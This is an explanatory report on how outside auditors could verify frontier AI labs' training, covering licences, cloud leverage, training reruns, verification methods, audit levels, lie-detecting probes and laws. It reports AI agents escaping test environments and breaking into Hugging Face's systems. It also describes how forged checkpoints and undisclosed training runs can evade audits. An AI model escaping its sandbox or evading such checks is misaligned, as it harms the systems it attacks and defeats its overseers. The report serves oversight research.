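Maintainers can change the terms of future versions, but the case of Redis, an in-memory database, suggests that others would continue the old version under its existing licence. Arch Linux's *Valkey to replace Redis* records that Redis dropped its permissive licence for two more restrictive ones on 20 March 2024. Eight days later, the Linux Foundation (2024) announced Valkey, a fork that continued from Redis 7.2.4 under the old licence. Arch Linux, a Linux-based operating system, told its users to switch and planned to support Redis for only about another two weeks.

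If PyTorch's maintainers made audits a condition of using the next version, its users could fork the current one. Meta and Nvidia, which are among the companies that write most of PyTorch, would have strong reason to join the fork. Each lab would then avoid most of the cost of maintaining a private fork.

A foundation is in no better position to audit labs. It may own a project's name and can stop a company from calling its fork PyTorch, but a lab with a secret fork wouldn't publicize it. The PyTorch Foundation's first board also included people from AI and chip companies, and a board like that would be voting on whether to inspect its members' employers and their best customers.

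### Licences that ask for more

Some open-source licences are much more demanding. The Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (AGPL, 2007) is meant for server software. Anyone who alters an AGPL program and lets people use it over a network must offer those users the altered source code free of charge.

If vLLM had this licence, a lab that sold access to its models through an altered version would probably have to offer its customers the altered code, and they might learn as much from it as developers learned about MODEL1 from DeepSeek's code. The lab might argue that its customers interact only with other software placed in front of vLLM. A lab that broke the terms could lose the right to use vLLM, though a first offender could keep that right by fixing the violation within 30 days of being notified.

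The AGPL would do very little to expose a model that stays inside the lab, where only employees use it. The licence lets people run altered versions privately "without conditions", and lets them hand the code to a cloud company that runs it for them alone. It also covers a program's output only if the output is itself a version of the program, which a trained model normally isn't. A lab could therefore train a model with an AGPL framework and keep both the model and its changes to the framework secret.

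Maintainers could write a new licence that, for instance, required anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to admit an inspector, but most programmers would not call the result open source. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (Open Source Initiative, 2006) explains that an open-source licence must not discriminate against any person or group, or restrict what people use the software for. These rules exist partly because the movement wanted businesses to join. Such a licence may not even make compliance with export controls a condition, though it may remind users to obey the law.

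Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, allow people to use an AI model but forbid certain harmful uses. *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, a webinar held by the Open Source Initiative, traces them to worries about developers releasing AI without enough ethical thought, prompted by events such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Some participants wanted to call such models "responsible source" to avoid diluting the term "open source".

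Enforcing an audit licence is a bigger problem than deciding what to call it. The copyright holders would have to find out that a lab was using the version released under that licence, but they can't see who runs their code. Labs could also keep using the last version released under the old terms.

### Conditions set by chipmakers and cloud companies

Chipmakers have more leverage, and some of it comes from software. Nvidia's CUDA toolkit and its best-known mathematical libraries are closed, so Nvidia can attach new conditions to new versions in a way that PyTorch's maintainers can't. It already plans to make some overseas companies that rent out its chips install tracking software. But if Nvidia insisted on inspecting models, its biggest customers would buy more chips from Google and Amazon, and they might well object to a supplier seeing their secrets. A chipmaker is unlikely to insist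 on inspections unless a government makes all its competitors do the same.

Cloud companies can act faster, as Microsoft showed in 2025. The Guardian had reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft examined its business records, including how much storage the customer used, but said it did not look at the stored content because of its privacy commitments. In September it switched off some of the unit's services. It could have done so earlier, but it did not know how the unit was using them until journalists reported it.

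A cloud company that rents chips to a frontier lab is in much the same position. It can set rules on acceptable use and enforce them by cutting the lab off, but someone first has to tell it about a breach, and it would lose a customer worth billions of dollars a year. If a rival lab owns the data centre, an audit would look a lot like spying, as it would if xAI inspected Anthropic's training jobs.

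### Rerunning a stretch of training

Shared software is more useful to an auditor who has already gained access. Many engineers outside the labs know PyTorch and JAX, so an auditor can hire people who can read a lab's code without months of preparation. The auditor can also bring ready-made tools, such as a few lines of PyTorch that record the numbers passing through one of a model's layers.

An auditor could go further and repeat part of the training. Labs save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If a lab also records its settings and the data it used between two checkpoints, the auditor can load the earlier one, repeat the same steps and compare the result with the later one. A match is good evidence that the lab's record of that stretch is true.

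Getting an exact match is surprisingly difficult, because computers round numbers. A common 16-bit format keeps 11 binary digits, which is enough for every whole number up to 2048 but only for even numbers between 2048 and 4096. It can't hold 2049, which lies halfway between 2048 and 2050, and the usual rule for ties rounds it down to 2048. The answer to a sum therefore depends on the order of the additions:

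- (2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048 + 1 = 2048
- 2048 + (1 + 1) = 2048 + 2 = 2050

In bfloat16, another 16-bit format popular for training, the same thing happens at 256. Chips usually keep running totals in 32 bits, which makes the errors much smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

To calculate one number inside a model, a chip may add thousands of products, which it splits into groups to save time. A different kernel, compiler, type of chip or cluster size may change the grouping. Two otherwise identical runs may then differ at first only in the last digit of a few numbers, but every later step builds on those numbers, so the differences grow. PyTorch has a setting that makes many operations repeatable, but its developers warn that results may still differ between versions and kinds of hardware.

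So the auditor needs matching code and hardware. Public software supplies only some of the code, because labs share their frameworks but write many of their own kernels, which largely determine the order of the additions. The lab would have to hand over the part of its software that it is least likely to have published. DeepSeek is a partial exception because it has published DeepGEMM, the library it used in place of Nvidia's to get identical results every time, which would also help an auditor.

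The cost of an audit depends on how much of the training the auditor repeats. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took 56 days to train on 1,024 chips. If its developers had divided that run into 1,000 equal segments, each would take about 80 minutes to rerun on a similar cluster. If they had falsified a tenth of the segments, an auditor who reran 44 at random would have a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one. Those checks would take about two and a half days and cost about $120,000, compared with $2.75 million for the original run. If the developers had falsified only one segment, the same 44 checks would find it less than 5 per cent of the time.

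The lab also has to store a checkpoint for each segment. Checkpoints of the larger Apertus model take up 1.2 terabytes each, so 1,000 of that size would fill 1.2 petabytes.

### Methods for verifying training, and their weaknesses

Jia and colleagues described a version of this check in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They meant it for disputes over who had trained a model, and tested it on small image classifiers. To save work, their verifier reran only the steps that had changed the model most, and it accepted small mismatches because of the rounding problem. In 2022 other researchers showed that a cheat could exploit this tolerance by making up checkpoints that passed, using less computing than honest training.

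Srivastava, Arora and Boneh tried to remove the mismatch altogether in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). The trainer calculates with extra digits, rounds the results, and records which way it rounded the close cases so that the auditor can round them the same way. They got exact matches across three types of Nvidia chip, but the extra digits slow training and the rounding records take up storage. They tested the method on a language model with 117 million parameters, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro has more than 13,000 times as many.

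*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adds a test that takes less compute because the auditor doesn't have to rerun any training. Models tend to do unusually well on text they have just been trained on, so an auditor can check whether a checkpoint does unusually well on the data the lab says it had just used. The test would probably catch a lab that had swapped most of the data, but it might miss a small amount of undeclared text.

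An auditor might be able to check a lab's training without seeing the model. In a zero-knowledge proof, the lab produces a mathematical certificate that it carried out a calculation correctly, and the certificate reveals nothing else about the calculation. Abbaszadeh and colleagues did this for neural network training in 2024. Checking the proof took a fraction of a second, but producing it took about 15 minutes for each training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. A large language model has thousands of times as many parameters and may need hundreds of thousands of steps, so no lab could use this method for a frontier model without enormous improvements.

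All four methods begin with a record that the lab supplies. They can show that a declared training run produced a declared model, but they can't detect a run that the lab left out. To find one, an auditor has to account for the rest of the lab's chips. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting and warn that it is technically hard, so less thorough audits will probably have to rely on the lab's own statements about how it used its computers. In 2024, such an audit of OpenAI would have had to rely on the company's statements for nine tenths of its research computing.

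### What a list of components would tell an auditor

Some governments want companies to keep a software bill of materials, a list of all the components in a program. A typical entry gives the component's name, version, supplier and the other components it needs. SPDX maintains a widely used format for these lists. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, makers of many digital products will need such a list from December 2027, but the law covers products on the market, not software that a company runs only for itself.

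An up-to-date list would have been useful in March 2026, when thousands of companies had to find out whether they had installed the poisoned version of LiteLLM. It would also help an auditor set up matching software to rerun part of the training. If the list included a digital fingerprint of each file, the auditor could compare the lab's PyTorch with the public version and see which files the lab had changed.

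The most interesting entry on a frontier lab's software list would probably be a private program with an uninformative name and a version number. The list wouldn't show what data the program processed, how long it ran or what the finished model could do. Newer formats also have entries for datasets and models, but the lab fills them in and could leave out a secret model.

### The access that auditors are asking for

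Recent investigations have had much less access than any of this would need. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices answering seven questions agreed in advance. They could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove anything non-public from their report.

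Brundage and colleagues propose four increasingly demanding levels of audit. Their cost estimates are rough, and their dates reflect what they believed in January 2026 would be possible with enough investment.

| Level | Typical access | Rough cost | Feasible | Would it find a hidden training run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks of tests on several versions of a system, with some private documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already | No |
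| 2 | Months of work, with samples of training logs, records of computing and staff interviews | $1 million or more | During 2026 | No |
| 3 | Years of continuous monitoring, with full access to models, data and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Early 2027 at best | Major ones, if the compute accounts are good |
| 4 | Tamper-evident records, checks on the chips and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Late 2027 at best | Even fairly small ones |

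They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 fairly soon for the most advanced ones. So the audits they want first would miss a secret model if the lab was determined to hide it. These audits could still uncover carelessness, selective reporting and gaps between a lab's policies and what its staff do.

The estimates may also be too low if an auditor wants to rerun training. For a model that cost $300 million to train, rerunning 44 of 1,000 segments would cost about $13 million, more than a year of the most thorough audit in the table. An auditor of a frontier lab would probably rerun fewer segments and rely more on logs.

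Shared software appears in this scheme at two levels. At level 3, the remaining risks include unnoticed faults in open-source code, which could affect every lab and the auditor's own tools. At level 4, the software that records what happened to a model should be open source, and experts should have proved mathematically that it works, so that the lab, the auditor and perhaps a foreign government can each check it. They could check this recording software just as well if the lab had written all its training software itself.

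Under the proposal, if a company withholds something without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst and say so, as financial auditors may do. Labs need not show everything to everyone. The nonprofit OpenMined has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to test software that protects both the lab's model and the evaluator's questions, though so far only on small systems.

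### How much access, data and computing is enough

Goyal and colleagues measured how far an auditor can replace one resource with another. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audits. They varied how much of the audited model each probe could access, how many examples it had and how large it was.

In the audit closest to frontier models, the probe had to tell whether a language model was lying. The models were four open-weight ones with 24 to 72 billion parameters. On the scale used, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

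| What the probe could see | With 100 transcripts | With 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| The reply and the probabilities of its words | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one of the model's inner layers | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe given 100 transcripts and one of the model's inner layers did slightly better than one given 3,000 transcripts alone. Adding more layers made almost no difference, and making the probe 25 times as large helped only a little. In a second audit, the probe had to detect whether a developer had substituted the answer to a different question. With only the final answer, it did no better than chance, however many examples it had. But for measuring whether a model treated two groups equally, more questions and a larger probe helped more than access to the model's internals.

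This is encouraging for labs that worry about their secrets, because an auditor may need much less than the whole model. However, the lie detectors performed poorly on lies that were not in their training data, with an average score of 0.67. Two of the three audits also used tiny models that Goyal and colleagues had made themselves. Their measure of computing was only the size of the probe, which is trivial compared with the computing needed to repeat a training run. None of these resources would help an auditor test a model that nobody had disclosed.

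### Whether the staff understand the work

An auditor who interviews a lab's engineers assumes that they know what their systems do, and that assumption is becoming less safe. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. They quote an Anthropic employee who sometimes has "no idea what I've been up to anymore."

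The proposed audit resembles a thesis defence. An auditor picks a piece of work, such as a new dataset or a change to the training recipe, studies it, and calls in the people responsible at short notice. For up to about ninety minutes, they explain its design, its results and how it fails, without asking an AI for the answers. At least one of them must understand each important part, but nobody has to explain why the finished model behaves as it does, since no one in the field can fully do that. If the team fails, the lab must pause every release that depends on the work until the team can show that they understand it.

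The number of audits needed is calculated in the same way as the number of checks on training segments. If a quarter of a lab's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If only one in twenty would fail, the auditor needs 90 audits for the same chance.

Most of the evidence for this proposal comes from shared software. Bodkin and colleagues examined public AI projects from 224 organisations, with between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes per quarter. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36 per cent as many comments per line of code as in early 2024 on changes that showed signs of AI use, and 46 per cent as many on other changes. The typical regular contributor was also submitting nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may be writing about as many comments as before, spread over far more code. Either way, maintainers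 have less attention for each change, including any from a lab that reveal something about its work.

No lab has tried a comprehension audit yet. Bodkin and colleagues admit that a covert project could escape one, and they rely on labs to internally track anything that uses a lot of computing. But the audit addresses a weakness in the other proposals. If a lab's AI maintains a private fork that none of its engineers has read, an auditor could interview them all, get honest answers, and still learn very little about the fork.

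### What the law allows

Most of these audits depend on the lab's consent unless a law requires them. On 5 December 2026 the main routes stood as follows.

| Route | Status | What it provides | Does it reach unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Commission may demand documents and test models | Partly, and lawyers disagree how far |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Published safety plans, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | Yes, but through the lab's own account |
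| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | Probably, much as in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Yearly independent audits of large developers | Probably, where the lab's safety plan covers them |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | Not yet clear |
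| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Government approval before release | Only those a lab wants to release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside labs | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | A federal regulator and evaluations | Not clear |

The EU has the strongest powers in force. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* explains that the Commission can evaluate models and restrict their sale. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act also allows the Commission to request source code. A lab that intends to sell a model in Europe must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its training will pass 10²⁵ operations, so the notice may be due before training ends.

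However, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. That exemption may soon be tested. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps within weeks, over agents that had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers think the exemption means the Act does not cover such tests. If they are right, a lab could keep a model in testing for a long time before the Commission could inspect it.

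California deals with internal models more directly. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The state has no auditor to check the labs' conclusions. Its incident-reporting rules are also narrow. Goyal and colleagues point out that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in, because the law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

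New York modelled the final version of its law on California's, but Illinois went further. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of frontier AI developers. Because the audits cover a developer rather than a single product, auditors should have some reason to ask about internal models. But the first audits are more than a year away, and their value will depend on how much the auditors are allowed to see.

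The White House accord is faster but weaker. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check. The commitments are also voluntary. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators access like an employee's. That could matter more than the accord if the evaluators are free to examine whatever they choose.

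Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compares the three proposals in Congress, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act's approval would come too late for a model that a lab uses internally and never releases. The SAFE AI Act would do the most about secret models, since evaluators working inside a lab could see them in use, but most of its measures would not begin for 18 months.

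None of these routes depends on shared software. The Commission can threaten a lab because the lab wants European customers, and the states can because the lab does business in them. If every lab replaced PyTorch, their duties would be the same. A government could try to work through the software, for example by making maintainers add a function that reports large training runs, but a lab could quickly delete the function from its own copy.

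Unlike reliance on open-source software, reliance on computing suppliers gives an official with legal powers a second set of records. If Anthropic's list of training jobs accounted for 70 per cent of the chip time on its cloud bills, an investigator would know to ask about the other 30 per cent. Google owns most of its chips and data centres, so an investigator there would have to start with Google's own accounts.
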